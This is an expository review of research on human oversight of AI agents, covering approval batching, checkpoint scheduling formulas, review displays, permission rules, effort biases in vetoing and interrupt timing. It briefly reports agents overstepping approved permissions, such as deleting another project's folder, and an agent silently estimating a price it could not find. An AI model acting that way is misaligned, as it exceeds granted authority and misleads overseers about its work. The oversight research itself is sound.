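A constant *d* treats every minute of waiting as equally bad, which is wrong for a request with a deadline, such as an appointment that someone else may take. *Optimal Batching with Abandonment* (2026) analyses batches whose items can drop out while they wait. The best rule is still to release the batch at a threshold that the operator can compute directly. At that threshold, the nominal value of the batch is still rising, but further waiting would erode it. The paper leaves batches with several classes of item to future research, and an agent's requests would usually be mixed in this way. A simple remedy is to send an urgent request at once, together with any that are waiting, since the overseer has to do the set-up anyway.

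An irreversible action that is already under way cannot wait either. One that has not started often can wait, but it should not be batched with routine items. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to an automated policy and keeping human review for irreversible, high-impact or novel ones. Batches suit the actions in between, which are risky enough to need approval but can be undone.

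Reviewers also give each item less attention when a list is long. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and finds that a system that asks for more approvals can be less safe than one that asks for fewer. The model was not tested with human reviewers, but the effect is easy to add to the batch formula. If 5% of the actions are wrong, and each extra request in a batch lowers the chance of catching any given error by two percentage points, the expected loss from errors per request grows linearly with batch size, as does the loss from waiting. With an 80-second set-up and errors that take 100 seconds to fix, the best batch size is still 8. If an error does harm worth 6,000 seconds, as in the earlier example of a mistaken payment, the best batch size is 3.

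*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests planting known errors among the approvals to measure how many the overseers catch. This would show how fast their attention falls. But each planted error takes a full intervention, so an overseer who types by gaze should be given very few.

How the overseer can answer matters as much as the length of the list. If each of eight actions is right 95% of the time, all eight are right in 66% of batches. An overseer who can only approve or reject the whole batch must therefore either let an error through or reject good actions in about one batch in three. If they can mark exceptions and approve the rest, they need an average of 1.4 inputs per batch instead of eight. Marking one line out of eight is slower than answering yes or no, and takes someone who scans with a switch about five seconds at 1.5 seconds per option. An accidental "approve all"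 also lets eight actions through at once, so it needs a veto window, during which the overseer can still cancel them.

### Steps that depend on one another

Unlike the requests in a batch, which may be unrelated, later steps in a task often depend on earlier ones. If an agent picks the wrong date early in booking a trip, it will book the flight, hotel and taxi for the wrong day. One option is for the agent to seek approval for the whole plan in advance. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a research system, ACE, that replaces step-by-step prompts with one decision on an abstract plan. Devin, a commercial coding agent, asks for approval of the plan and again for the finished code. A good plan can still go wrong in execution, so the designer has to decide where the agent should pause for a check.

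For *When Should Users Check?* (2026), Zhou, Roy and colleagues first watched eight people use three commercial agents for shopping, travel booking, paperwork, image editing and a cooking game. In most tasks the participants could only check the result at the end, and seven of the eight disliked this. They did not want to check every step either. One said that if they had to, "I'd rather do it myself".

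People mostly followed the same cycle of confirmation, diagnosis and correction. In all 40 trials, they checked whether the result looked right. In 35, they went on to diagnose a problem, usually by going through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. In 33, they told the agent what to correct, and the agent redid the work from that step on. People missed an error in five trials.

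### The checkpoint model

Zhou and colleagues use this cycle to calculate where to put checkpoints, the points at which the agent pauses for the overseer to check the work so far. They assume that each result is clearly right or wrong, that one error spoils everything after it, and that the overseer always finds the first error. Let *C* be the time to confirm at a checkpoint, *D* the time to diagnose one step, *K* the time to explain a correction, and *R* the time to redo one step. Their model lets these times differ from step to step, but treating them as constant keeps the formula short.

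Suppose the overseer has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next checkpoint comes after step *j*. Let *V*(*i*) be the expected time from step *i* to a correct result with the best choice of checkpoints. The expected time with the next checkpoint at *j* is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + P(all steps right) × *V*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [(*m* − *i*)*D* + *K* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*R* + *V*(*m* − 1)],

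where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. If all is well, the overseer has spent only *C* and continues from *j*. If the first error is at step *m*, they look through *m* − *i* steps and explain the correction, and the agent redoes everything from *m* to *j*. They then continue from *m* − 1, because the repaired step could fail again.

*V*(*i*) is the smallest of the values *T*(*i*, *j*), so the formula depends on its own results for later steps. Dynamic programming therefore works backwards. From the second-to-last step, the only possible checkpoint is at the end. The program computes the value for that checkpoint, moves one step back, compares the two checkpoints now possible, and continues this way to the start. For a task of 16 steps, it compares only 136 pairs. If the agent changes its plan after a correction, the program runs again on the remaining steps.

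#### A plan with two steps

Take a plan of two steps, each right 80% of the time. The overseer always checks at the end, and the question is whether to check after the first step as well. Writing out both options and subtracting one from the other leaves three terms, and the middle check pays when

0.8*C* < 0.16*D* + 0.20*R*.

In 80% of cases, the first step is right and the middle check adds an extra confirmation. In a subset of these, 16% of all cases, the second step is wrong, and the middle check saves diagnosing the first step again. In the other 20% of cases, the first step is wrong, and the middle check saves redoing the second. The correction time *K* cancels out because the overseer has to explain an error no matter when they find it.

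In their simulations, Zhou and colleagues find that slower confirmation moves the checkpoints further apart. Slower diagnosis moves them closer together. A motor impairment slows both, so overseers who have one should not necessarily check less often. The table uses a redo time of 20 seconds.

| Overseer | *C* | *D* | 0.8*C* | 0.16*D* + 0.20*R* | Middle check pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 s | 12 s | 3.2 | 5.9 | Yes |
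| Slower only at confirming | 8 s | 12 s | 6.4 | 5.9 | No |
| Slower at both | 8 s | 24 s | 6.4 | 7.8 | Yes |
| Nurse with gloves | 30 s | 2 s | 24.0 | 4.3 | No |

If diagnosing a step takes three times as long as confirming one, the middle check is worthwhile when a confirmation takes less than 12.5 seconds. If diagnosis takes more than five times as long, the check is worthwhile however slow the overseer is. Diagnosis could easily take that long with a switch or gaze keyboard, where confirming is one selection but diagnosing means opening each step, looking at a screenshot and going back. The nurse spends most of the time on set-up, which has to be repeated at every checkpoint but not for a diagnosis, so the middle check is worthwhile only if redoing a step takes about two minutes or more.

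This analysis accounts only for time. If the first step sends a payment, the overseer should check before that step, regardless of the formula's result. Zhou and colleagues leave such mandatory checkpoints for future work.

### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent on shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did the tasks once with checkpoints placed by the model and once with a single check at the end. In the model, each step had an assumed 87.5% to 93% chance of being right, depending on the task.

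Checkpoints cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.5%), and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them. Checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. People spent more time on confirmations in total, though each one took 38% less time because it covered fewer steps.

Agents were running for 78% of the total time, and much of the saving came from redoing less work. This helps someone who sits and waits for the agent. But a nurse who returns to a patient while the agent works loses little when the agent repeats a step, so *R* is close to zero and extra checkpoints are mostly a burden. Three quarters of the participants disagreed that checkpoints disrupted their flow, but they had no other work for the checkpoints to interrupt.

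The simulated agents followed a script, and each run in the comparison contained an error. At the error rates the model assumed, about a third of real runs would contain none, and checkpoints would only add time to those. Other runs would contain several errors, which should favour early checks, so the time saved in real use could be larger or smaller. Participants also reported errors with a click, without having to type out what was wrong. The experiment compared the model's schedule only with a single check at the end, so it supports checking along the way but does not show that this schedule beats a simpler one, such as a check every four steps.

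More reliable agents need fewer checkpoints. In the simulations, when each step of a 16-step task is right 99% of the time, the best schedule is one check at the end. But better agents also take on longer tasks. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time, about as often as a 10-step task at 90% per step.

### Reviewing finished work

The checkpoint model assumes that an overseer who looks will see the error. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on finished work in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They ran three studies, with twelve people each, using Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that records its steps in text and screenshots.

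In the first study, people found the record long and repetitive and missed small but important errors. One task was to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent had not found the youth price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. Two participants wanted the agent to batch its clarifying questions into one interruption.

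The second study compared three kinds of summary. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they had a list of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. The tasks differed between the summaries, so these figures are only a rough guide. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

In the third study, the researchers linked such a list to the full record and compared this display with the ordinary one. People who spotted an error took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, which is no meaningful difference with twelve people. However, when people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The speed-up is uncertain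 because the samples are small and the confidence interval for the time saving includes zero.

The reported averages also imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small difference in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected with the old display. The chance of catching an error, *h* in the ask-or-act rule, was therefore about 54% with both displays. A review with the new display took 221 seconds on average, so it was worth doing only if the expected loss from errors exceeded about 410 seconds.

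Faster reviews help people with little time, but a row of green ticks may also lead them to stop looking. Reviewing shorter stretches of work might help, though this study did not test that. Four people in the first study asked to be able to return to a particular step, change it and let the agent continue from there, which would probably help slow overseers.

### Standing permissions

With batches and checkpoints, the overseer reviews specific actions. A standing permission is instead a rule, set once, that approves or forbids a whole class of future actions, such as "always reorder this medication when it runs low". It works like a batch that includes requests nobody has made yet. Requests covered by the rule don't have to wait, and the rule saves more time the longer it lasts. If setting it takes *w* seconds and each request it replaces would take *c* seconds, then after *w*/*c* requests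 the rule has saved as much time as it took to set.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured this with 113 people who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. One group was asked to approve every action. Another group first set four rules, on spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and then received 10.9 requests on average. The group with rules spent 129 seconds in total, including the time to set them, and the first group spent 142, which was not a reliable difference. But setting the rules took only about 31 seconds, so if they had stayed in force for a second day, they would have saved nearly a third of the time spent approving every action that day. Seven fewer requests a day would matter much more to someone who answers by gaze than they did to these participants.

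The group with rules also let through more actions that went beyond their instructions, mostly because they had told the assistant to ask them and then said yes. A rule that tells the system to ask does not reduce the effort of intervening. The categories were also too broad. Spending, sending and deleting each included some actions the task needed and some it did not, so neither "always" nor "never" was right.

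A broad permission can be a mistake even when the average risk seems to justify it. Suppose an agent sends 100 messages, of which 98 are routine, with a 0.5% chance of error each, and two go to new recipients, with a 30% chance each. The average is 1.1%, below the 2.2% deferral threshold from the earlier example, so a decision based on the average would allow every message. Using that example's figures, asking about every message loses 211 seconds to effort and errors, and allowing them all loses 109. Allowing messages to known recipients and asking about the two to new ones reduces the loss to 59 seconds, because those two interventions cover most of the risk.

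In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) measured how much a broad permission can miss by replaying 50 sessions in which developers had used AI agents. In 291 of 1,435 actions, the agent went beyond what the developer had approved, for instance by deleting a folder that belonged to another project. A blanket permission for a whole tool flagged none of these, since "always allow" applies whatever the tool is doing. ConLeash, a program that limits each permission to a certain place, destination, kind of data and effect, flagged 278. The researchers labelled the sessions using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, which favours it, but the blanket permission would have scored zero under any definition.

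ConLeash offers the limits as a short list, such as this file, this folder or the whole project, so the overseer can set a rule with one selection. In a separate test with 16 people, such rules covered 42% of the agent's actions without another request. A list suits slow input because typing a rule by gaze could take minutes. However, the options take longer to read than a plain yes or no, and nobody in the test had to select them by gaze or switch.

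Users often grant blanket permissions because they get too many requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts 80 cases of automatic approval among 290 reports about agents and files, and explains that some users turn it on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. People who find each prompt physically hard to answer have even more reason to turn it on.

Permissions also need to be easy to withdraw. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) finds that people grant much less after an agent has made a mistake, so an old permission may reflect trust that the overseer no longer has. Yet of 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. In *AC4A* (2026), a system in which users can grant overlapping permissions, access can continue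 under a second permission after the user removes the first. Users have to keep track of this themselves, which is demanding for someone who needs several seconds to open each entry in a list. Permissions that expire after a set time, or at the first error, would spare them the search, though they would occasionally have to renew one.

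## Laboratory experiments: how effort changes what people report

The calculations so far treat *h*, the chance that an overseer catches an error, as independent of how hard the error is to report. Psychologists have tested a simple version of that assumption by asking people what they see on a screen and making one of the two possible answers harder to give.

### Moving dots and a stiffening handle

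*Perceptual decisions are biased by the cost to act* (Hagura, Haggard and Diedrichsen, 2017) reports four such experiments. Participants watched a cloud of dots in which some drifted together to the left or right while the rest moved at random. They held a robotic handle in each hand and moved the left one 15 cm to report leftward motion or the right one to report rightward motion.

At first both handles resisted equally. Then one became very slightly stiffer each time the participant moved it, until it resisted 1.8 times as much as the other. Seven of the 52 participants noticed, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

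The researchers measured what percentage of the dots had to move together for a person to give each answer half the time. In the first experiment, this balance point shifted by 4.3 percentage points. Someone who had been evenly split when no dots moved together would now be evenly split when about 4% of them moved towards the side that took more effort to report.

| Experiment | People analysed | Task while the resistance rose | Shift when answering by hand | Effect on spoken answers |
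|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Judging dots | 4.3 points | Not tested |
| 2 | 9 | Reaching where an arrow pointed | 4.3 points | Not tested |
| 3 | 14 | Judging dots | 7.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 4 | 12 | Judging dots | 4.4 points | Fewer reports of motion towards the costly side |

In the third experiment, people alternated between ten answers by hand and ten by voice. Saying "left" takes no more effort than saying "right", yet when they spoke, 12 of the 14 also avoided the direction that took more effort to report by hand. Perhaps they had come to avoid the word itself, so the fourth experiment had people say "yes" or "no" to whether they could see motion in a named direction. They still became more reluctant to report motion towards the stiff side.

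The fourth experiment also distinguished sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell real motion from random motion, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before saying "yes". Raising the effort needed to report one direction made the criterion for that direction stricter but did not change sensitivity. An overseer affected in the same way would detect faults as well as before but want more evidence before reporting one.

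Hagura and colleagues then asked which stage of the decision effort changes. In the standard model of such choices, a person adds up evidence until the total reaches the limit for one of the two answers. Effort could distort the evidence, so that the dots seem to drift towards the easy side, or it could move the starting point closer to the easy answer, which then needs less evidence. These two effects would produce different response times, and the data favoured a shift in the starting point. A model in which only the starting point moved received 79% of the statistical weight, while one in which only the evidence was distorted received less than 0.1%.

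These weights varied widely when the researchers resampled the participants. In the published reviews, the reviewers also objected to fitting a model to everyone's averaged data. Hagura and colleagues responded by fitting each person's data separately, and again found a reliable change only in the starting point. If that is right, strong evidence can still overcome the bias, and effort matters most for faults that are hard to judge.

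The effect on spoken answers faded quickly. In the fourth experiment it was weaker after about four answers, and the researchers estimate that it lasted 9 to 16 seconds. An overseer who switches from a tiring input method to an easy one would probably lose the bias within a minute.

### Other kinds of effort

Effort that comes from the arm's own mechanics, rather than from a machine, can also influence what people report. For *Motor Cost Influences Perceptual Decisions*, Marcos, Cos and colleagues (2015) had people report which way dots were moving by sliding a stylus along a curved path to one of two targets. One path ended in a direction in which the arm moves easily, and the other in a harder direction. This small difference influenced answers as much as an extra 6.6% of dots moving towards the easy side. People who were unsure could choose a "give-up" target, which was the easiest to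 reach, so the bias probably did not come only from guessing. The main analysis covered just seven people and excluded one who had shown no preference for the easier movement in an earlier test.

The difference in effort was subtle in both of these experiments, but Assarioti, van Beers and colleagues (2025) made it obvious in *Reaching Distance Influences Perceptual Decisions*. On a large touchscreen, one answer button was 15 cm from the starting point and the other was 38 cm away, with the near side changing at random. Swapping the near and far buttons moved the balance point by 9.9 percentage points on average, and 20 of 22 people showed the effect. All 23 people showed it when judging which of two striped patches was more upright. The effect persisted in a follow-up experiment that added an "I don't know" button.

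The fitted curves imply that when no dots moved together, people answered "right" about 61% of the time if the right button was nearer and just under half the time if the left button was nearer. Yet the far button took only a quarter of a second longer to reach. People who showed a strong bias with dots did not necessarily show one with stripes, so a designer could not measure an overseer's bias on one task and assume it holds for others.

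Judging dots and stripes is very different from approving a payment. Falandays, Spevack and colleagues (2021) used a somewhat closer task in *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface*, where 80 students answered moral and factual questions with a mouse. The software secretly slowed the cursor's sideways movement to 45% of normal whenever it headed for one of the two answers. Students chose the answer that was easier to reach 51.4% of the time, and none reported noticing that one side was slower. The effect was barely statistically significant and amounts to between one and two changed answers in a hundred. People may be much harder to sway when they have opinions or knowledge to draw on.

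Effort can also discourage people from correcting themselves. In *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making*, Burk, Ingram and colleagues (2014) had four people reach for a left or right target and let them swerve to the other one on the way. Three of the four swerved less often when the targets were farther apart, although swerving usually corrected a mistake. Their first choices hardly changed. Changes of mind occurred in only 1% to 5% of trials, and a force field that resisted the swerve had no detectable effect. Still, an overseer who starts to doubt an approval they have just given is in a similar position, especially if cancelling takes several more inputs.

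### Experiments that found no effect

In *Explicit effort may not influence perceptuomotor decision-making*, Manzone and Welsh (2023) tied a resistance band to people's wrists so that one answer always required stretching it. They found no bias in any of their four experiments. In three of them, statistical tests showed that the point at which people were equally likely to give either answer was practically the same whichever answer stretched the band.

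Assarioti and colleagues suggest that people adapted to the band because it never changed, or guessed the purpose of the experiment and corrected for it. In their own experiment, the buttons swapped places unpredictably. This is a serious reason for caution in applying their result to oversight, because a veto that takes more effort than an approval usually does so every time, and the overseer knows it. The overseer may learn to compensate, as the people with the band perhaps did.

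Effort unrelated to the answer also seems harmless. In *Does decision confidence reflect effort?*, Hagura, Esmaily and Bahrami (2023) had people judge dots while holding a handle steady against a force with one hand, then answer with the other. They found no evidence that the force changed people's choices or confidence. This suggests that a nurse whose arms ache from lifting patients would not become biased against reporting faults.

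A tiring response might still discourage people from thinking hard. In *Integrated control of non-motor and motor efforts during perceptual decision-making*, a pilot study with 23 people, participants chose between easy and difficult judgements. When the movements became more demanding, the group did not choose difficult judgements significantly less often, but 12 individuals mostly did. If some overseers react this way, they may check less carefully as well as veto less often.

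### What silence is worth

Suppose 5% of an agent's actions are faulty and the agent goes ahead unless the overseer vetoes. If the overseer vetoes 90% of the faulty actions and none of the good ones, then out of 1,000 actions, the overseer vetoes 45 and allows 955. Five of those 955 are faulty, so an action the overseer didn't veto has a 0.5% chance of being faulty. If vetoing takes so much effort that the overseer vetoes only 30% of the faulty actions, 985 actions go ahead and 35 of them are faulty. The chance is then 3.6%, not much below the original 5%.

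The dot experiments do not show that effort causes a fall that large. In the experiments by Assarioti and colleagues, swapping the buttons moved the criterion for dots by about a third of a standard deviation of the noise in people's judgements, and the criterion for stripes by nearly half. The same shift in an overseer who catches 90% of faults would reduce that share to about 80%. The chance that a fault is present when the overseer stays silent would then double to about 1%. A fall to 30% would take a shift roughly four to six times as large.

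But real vetoes can take far more effort than reaching an extra 23 cm. *Dissociating the Impact of Movement Time and Energy Costs on Decision-Making* cites earlier evidence that people judge longer-lasting movements as more effortful whatever their size, which suggests that slow input could feel effortful even when it requires little force. No experiment has measured how the bias grows when a veto takes ten seconds instead of half a second. Overseers may also deliberately skip a veto because the fault is not worth the trouble, and no dot experiment measures that choice.

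Another limitation is that the participants were mostly young adults without motor impairments. Falandays and colleagues excluded people whose disabilities would prevent simple hand actions. Someone who has typed by gaze for years may have learned to ignore the effort or become very selective about what deserves a response. Nearly all the experiments also required some movement for either answer, whereas an overseer can let an action pass without moving. This difference probably makes the problem worse for vetoes, but that is untested.

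### Systems that learn from interventions

Misreading silence has a lasting effect if the system also learns from it. Several methods train robots on the moments when a person takes over. An early one, *Learning from Interventions* by Spencer and colleagues, uses interventions to limit the robot's estimates of how good its actions are. *RLIF* (2023) penalizes the robot only when the person intervenes. Its more realistic simulated overseer intervenes only when the robot's action is worse than the alternative by more than a set margin. An overseer who finds intervening hard would have a wide margin, and the robot would receive no penalty for mistakes within it.

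Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) address this in *MILE*. They argue that a person who chooses not to intervene is indicating that the robot's actions are good enough, but their model of that choice includes effort. The probability of an intervention is

Φ(*g* − *c*),

where *g* is how much better the person's own action would be than what they expect the robot to do, and *c* is the effort of intervening on the same scale. To see what *c* changes, suppose *g* is 2 for faulty actions and 0 for good ones, and 5% of actions are faulty.

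| Effort *c* | Faulty actions vetoed | Good actions vetoed | Chance of a fault after silence | Chance of a fault after a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 90% | 24% | 0.7% | 16% |
| 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 3.5% | 72% |

When vetoing is hard, a veto is much stronger evidence that an action was wrong, but silence is weaker evidence that it was right. A system should therefore give more weight to a veto from someone who types with their eyes than to one from an office worker using a mouse, and less weight to the eye typist's silence.

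A system that ignores the effort of intervening could become far too confident. In the simpler example, 5% of actions are faulty, and an overseer who vetoes 30% of faults vetoes 1.5% of all actions. If the system assumes the overseer catches 90% of faults, it would estimate its error rate at 1.7%. The deferral threshold in the earlier example was 4.3% for an overseer who needs ten seconds per input, so the system would stop asking about these actions when it should still be asking.

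The right *c* is hard to find because a low number of vetoes is equally consistent with a reliable system and with an overseer who finds vetoing hard. Korkmaz and Bıyık set *c* by hand, and in their simulations they chose a value that kept interventions below 30% of the time. Their method did at least as well as the alternatives in all four simulated tasks, but it had an advantage because the simulated overseers followed the same model that the method assumes.

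Asking the overseer directly about a random sample of actions can separate the two explanations. If they reject 4.5% of the sampled actions but volunteer vetoes for only 1.5% of the rest, about two thirds of the faults they would recognise are going unreported. The estimate would be rough, because 200 requests would produce about nine rejections, plus or minus three. At ten requests a day, collecting them would take nearly three weeks, so here too the system would have to start from other people's data.

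Silence can fall short of approval for reasons other than effort. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) analysed how eight people supervised a simulated robot arm. People stepped in when the robot had stopped making progress over a longer stretch, and its individual actions just before an intervention were about as good as at other times. Silence after a single action may therefore mean only that the task still seems to be progressing. A simulated overseer based on progress ranked six learning methods in the same order as real people did, although the researchers had tuned it on data from real people.

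A system that learns when to ask for help can also learn the overseer's reluctance to intervene. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes a method that learns a person's criterion for intervening from past interventions and applies it to situations where nobody has intervened yet. If the person stepped in only for serious faults because intervening was tiring, the robot would learn to seek help only for serious faults. That may be a reasonable way to limit requests, but a lack of requests would not reliably show that the robot is right.

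The conditions that trigger interventions can also change what a system learns. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a simulated spacecraft learned to avoid interventions triggered by its vertical speed. When the triggering speeds included some that the expert pilot used, it learned to approach the landing area more slowly than the expert. An overseer who rarely intervenes could have the opposite effect, because the system would have no incentive to avoid mistakes that never draw a response.

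### Making approval and veto equally effortful

The obvious remedy is to give both answers the same button size, distance and dwell time, and the experiments support this indirectly. When Assarioti and colleagues hid the buttons until people had started to move, so nobody knew in advance which was nearer, the bias fell from 9.9 to 3.1 percentage points for dots and from 7.0 to 1.0 degrees for stripes. No study has yet tried the same with real approvals.

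Making approval and rejection equally easy to select does not help if silence counts as approval, because silence takes no effort. To equalize the effort, the overseer would have to answer every request instead of only vetoing faulty actions. For someone who answers by switch or gaze, this is reasonable only when a missed fault would do serious harm. For routine actions, it is better to keep the veto and treat silence as weak evidence of approval.

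Some input methods cannot make both answers equally easy to give. In switch scanning, one option always lights up first, and at 1.5 seconds per option the other takes 1.5 seconds longer. Alternating the order would cancel the bias on average but not for any particular decision, and the overseer would have to check the order each time. Always putting the veto first would favour vetoes, which is not necessarily safer. If 5% of actions are faulty, there are nineteen good actions for every bad one. If the bias raises the veto rate equally for both, putting the veto first is worthwhile only when a missed fault does more than nineteen times the harm of a mistaken veto. Using the earlier figure of 40 seconds for a mistaken veto, the threshold is 760 seconds. A faulty payment whose harm is equivalent to 6,000 seconds exceeds it, but an ordinary medication reorder that takes 100 seconds to sort out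 does not.

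## Experiments with busy overseers: the timing of requests

In the dot experiments, people had nothing to do except answer. Busy overseers have other work, and a request disrupts it more at some moments than at others. A system can reduce this disruption by sending fewer requests or by sending the same requests at better moments. With better timing, overseers still check every action that deserves a check, only a little later.

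### Waiting until the person is free

Postponement needs a time limit, because someone who stays busy would otherwise never see the request. In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005) studied a policy that holds a message until the person is free or the limit runs out. They analysed records from 113 colleagues at Microsoft who had set their own rules for when they counted as busy, based on computer activity and nearby conversation. Over three working days, they had 4,803 busy spells, which lasted 43 seconds on average. The great majority ended within one to two minutes.

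Horvitz and colleagues treat these durations as an upper bound on the wait, since a message can arrive partway through a spell. This holds for any single spell, but the average wait can be longer than the average spell because a message that arrives at a random moment is more likely to fall in a long spell than in a short one. The average wait is (μ² + σ²)/(2μ), where μ is the mean length of a spell and σ is the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 52 seconds, it is 53 seconds, ten seconds longer than the average spell. For most approval requests this would still be a short delay.

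They also compared two colleagues' email for one working week with the times when each was busy. A four-minute limit would have reduced the alerts that arrived at busy times from 20 to 4 for one and from 80 to none for the other. They didn't hold back any messages, so the comparison shows how soon people become free but not whether they would have worked better.

In *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, Achloptas and Horvitz use decision theory to choose the time limit for "bounded deferral", their term for postponement with a limit. A simple version weighs the expected wait against the overseer's time that it saves. Suppose an interruption takes ten seconds longer when the overseer is busy, and each minute of waiting counts as 1.25 seconds, as in the batch example. The system should then hold a request if it expects the overseer to be free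 within eight minutes. If the nurse is going to take off the gloves anyway, holding the request until then saves the whole 28-second set-up, so a wait of up to 22 minutes is worthwhile. But a sterile dressing does not divide into 43-second spells, so a limit that suits office workers would often run out while the nurse is still busy.

### Breaks within a task

Some moments are better than others for making a request, even of someone who works without stopping. Psychologists call the boundary between two units of action a breakpoint, and people who watch the same activity largely agree on where the breakpoints are. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) describes a program that detects breakpoints from a user's actions on a computer and holds notifications until the next one. For a programmer, switching from editing code to running it might be a small breakpoint, and switching from programming to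 a music player might be a large one.

In an experiment first published in 2008, 16 students spent about two hours designing a leisure space or programming image filters. Each received 16 notifications, which the program delivered either at once or at the next breakpoint. Waiting for a breakpoint delayed notifications by about 90 seconds on average, but it reduced frustration by 20% and the time people took to react by 25%. The number of notifications was the same either way, so the improvement came from timing alone. The study was small. Iqbal and Bailey also measured how quickly people returned to the main task, but did not report an improvement.

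The students benefited even though the version of the program in the experiment detected only 59% of breakpoints in programming and 52% in diagram editing, and could not distinguish large breakpoints from small ones. Earlier experiments had found that delivery at larger breakpoints reduces disruption more, and that delivery at very small ones may be no better than immediate delivery. Bailey and Konstan (2005) found that holding information for just a few seconds, until the boundary between two tasks, could greatly reduce disruption.

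The students also preferred to get notifications about their current task at a small or medium breakpoint, while they still had it in mind, and other notifications after they had left the task. An agent could likewise ask about a report when the overseer finishes writing a paragraph of it, and about an unrelated payment once the overseer has closed the document.

More recent research on AI programming assistants supports this approach. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), an assistant offered unprompted help at moments chosen by several rules of thumb. Programmers engaged with 53% of its 398 interventions, ignored or missed 35% and found 12% disruptive. Interventions worked best overall at boundaries between subtasks. For example, programmers engaged with 67% of those made when they ran their program. But engaging with an offer of help is easier than judging whether an action is safe, and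 the study did not test whether good timing makes people better at catching errors.

### Fixed times of day

A system that cannot detect when someone is free can deliver requests on a schedule. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues tested scheduled delivery with 237 smartphone owners in India in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019). After a week of normal use, an app delivered each person's notifications in one of four ways for two weeks: as usual, every hour, three times a day (at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm), or not at all. People could still open any app to check for messages. They answered a survey every evening, and the study's app recorded how often they unlocked their phones.

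| Average | As usual | Hourly | Three times a day | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention (1–5) | 2.52 | 2.40 | 2.08 | 2.59 |
| Stress (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.64 | 2.42 | 2.94 |
| Productivity, own rating (1–7) | 4.37 | 4.71 | 4.94 | 4.50 |
| Anxiety (1–7) | 2.68 | 2.75 | 2.89 | 3.17 |
| Fear of missing notifications (1–7) | 2.74 | 3.23 | 3.62 | 3.47 |
| Phone unlocks | 57 | 50 | 37 | 46 |

Receiving notifications in three batches a day helped people more than receiving none. Compared with the group with normal delivery, the group without notifications felt less interrupted but was no more attentive and was more anxious. Fitz and colleagues attribute the anxiety to a fear of missing something. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but had no other reliable effect.

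These results are less certain than the size of the experiment suggests. The researchers compared the groups on more than twenty measures without correcting for the number of comparisons, and several differences were only just significant. They also excluded 108 people who had answered too few surveys, though dropout rates were similar with and without the changed delivery.

The schedule would not suit most agents. A request that arrives at a random time between 9 am and 9 pm would wait three hours on average, leaving an agent that needs an answer idle. The batch-size formula gave an interval of 16 minutes for an overseer with a long set-up, but in this experiment even an hour was too short to make much difference. Perhaps people feel relief only when they can count on being left alone for a long stretch, which the formula does not account for. The group without notifications suggests that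 designing an agent never to ask may not solve the problem, because an overseer who hears nothing may worry or keep checking.

### Switches and time in control

A request from a robot often takes more than a yes or no. The overseer has to take over the controls, so the length of the takeover matters as well as its timing. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, defined the burden on a robot's supervisor as

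*B* = *LC* + *D*,

where *C* is the number of switches between robot and human control, *L* is the delay at each switch, and *D* is the time the human spends in control. One unit of time is the time a single action takes. A supervisor who takes over ten times for two actions each has a burden of 20*L* + 20, because every takeover needs a switch at the start and another at the end. Taking over twice for ten actions each reduces this to 4*L* + 20. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, write the burden as the number of takeovers times the sum of the two-way delay and the actions per takeover, which gives the same totals.

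With 28 seconds of set-up per takeover and 2 seconds per input, the nurse would need 320 seconds for ten short takeovers and 96 seconds for two long ones. The gaze typist, with no set-up and 30 seconds per input, would need 600 seconds either way.

LazyDAgger makes human takeovers fewer but longer. The robot asks for help when it predicts that its next action would differ a lot from the supervisor's, and it takes control back only when the difference has become much smaller. Hoque and colleagues tested this on a robot that smoothed and folded cloth, with ten attempts per method. SafeDAgger, an older method, succeeded twice and needed 53 switches and 34 human actions. LazyDAgger succeeded eight times and needed 21 switches and 43 human actions. It therefore took less of the supervisor's time than SafeDAgger whenever a switch took more than 0.28 times as long as an action. For the typist, that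 threshold is 8.4 seconds. If switches were quicker, LazyDAgger would take more of the typist's time, but it would still fold the cloth successfully more often.

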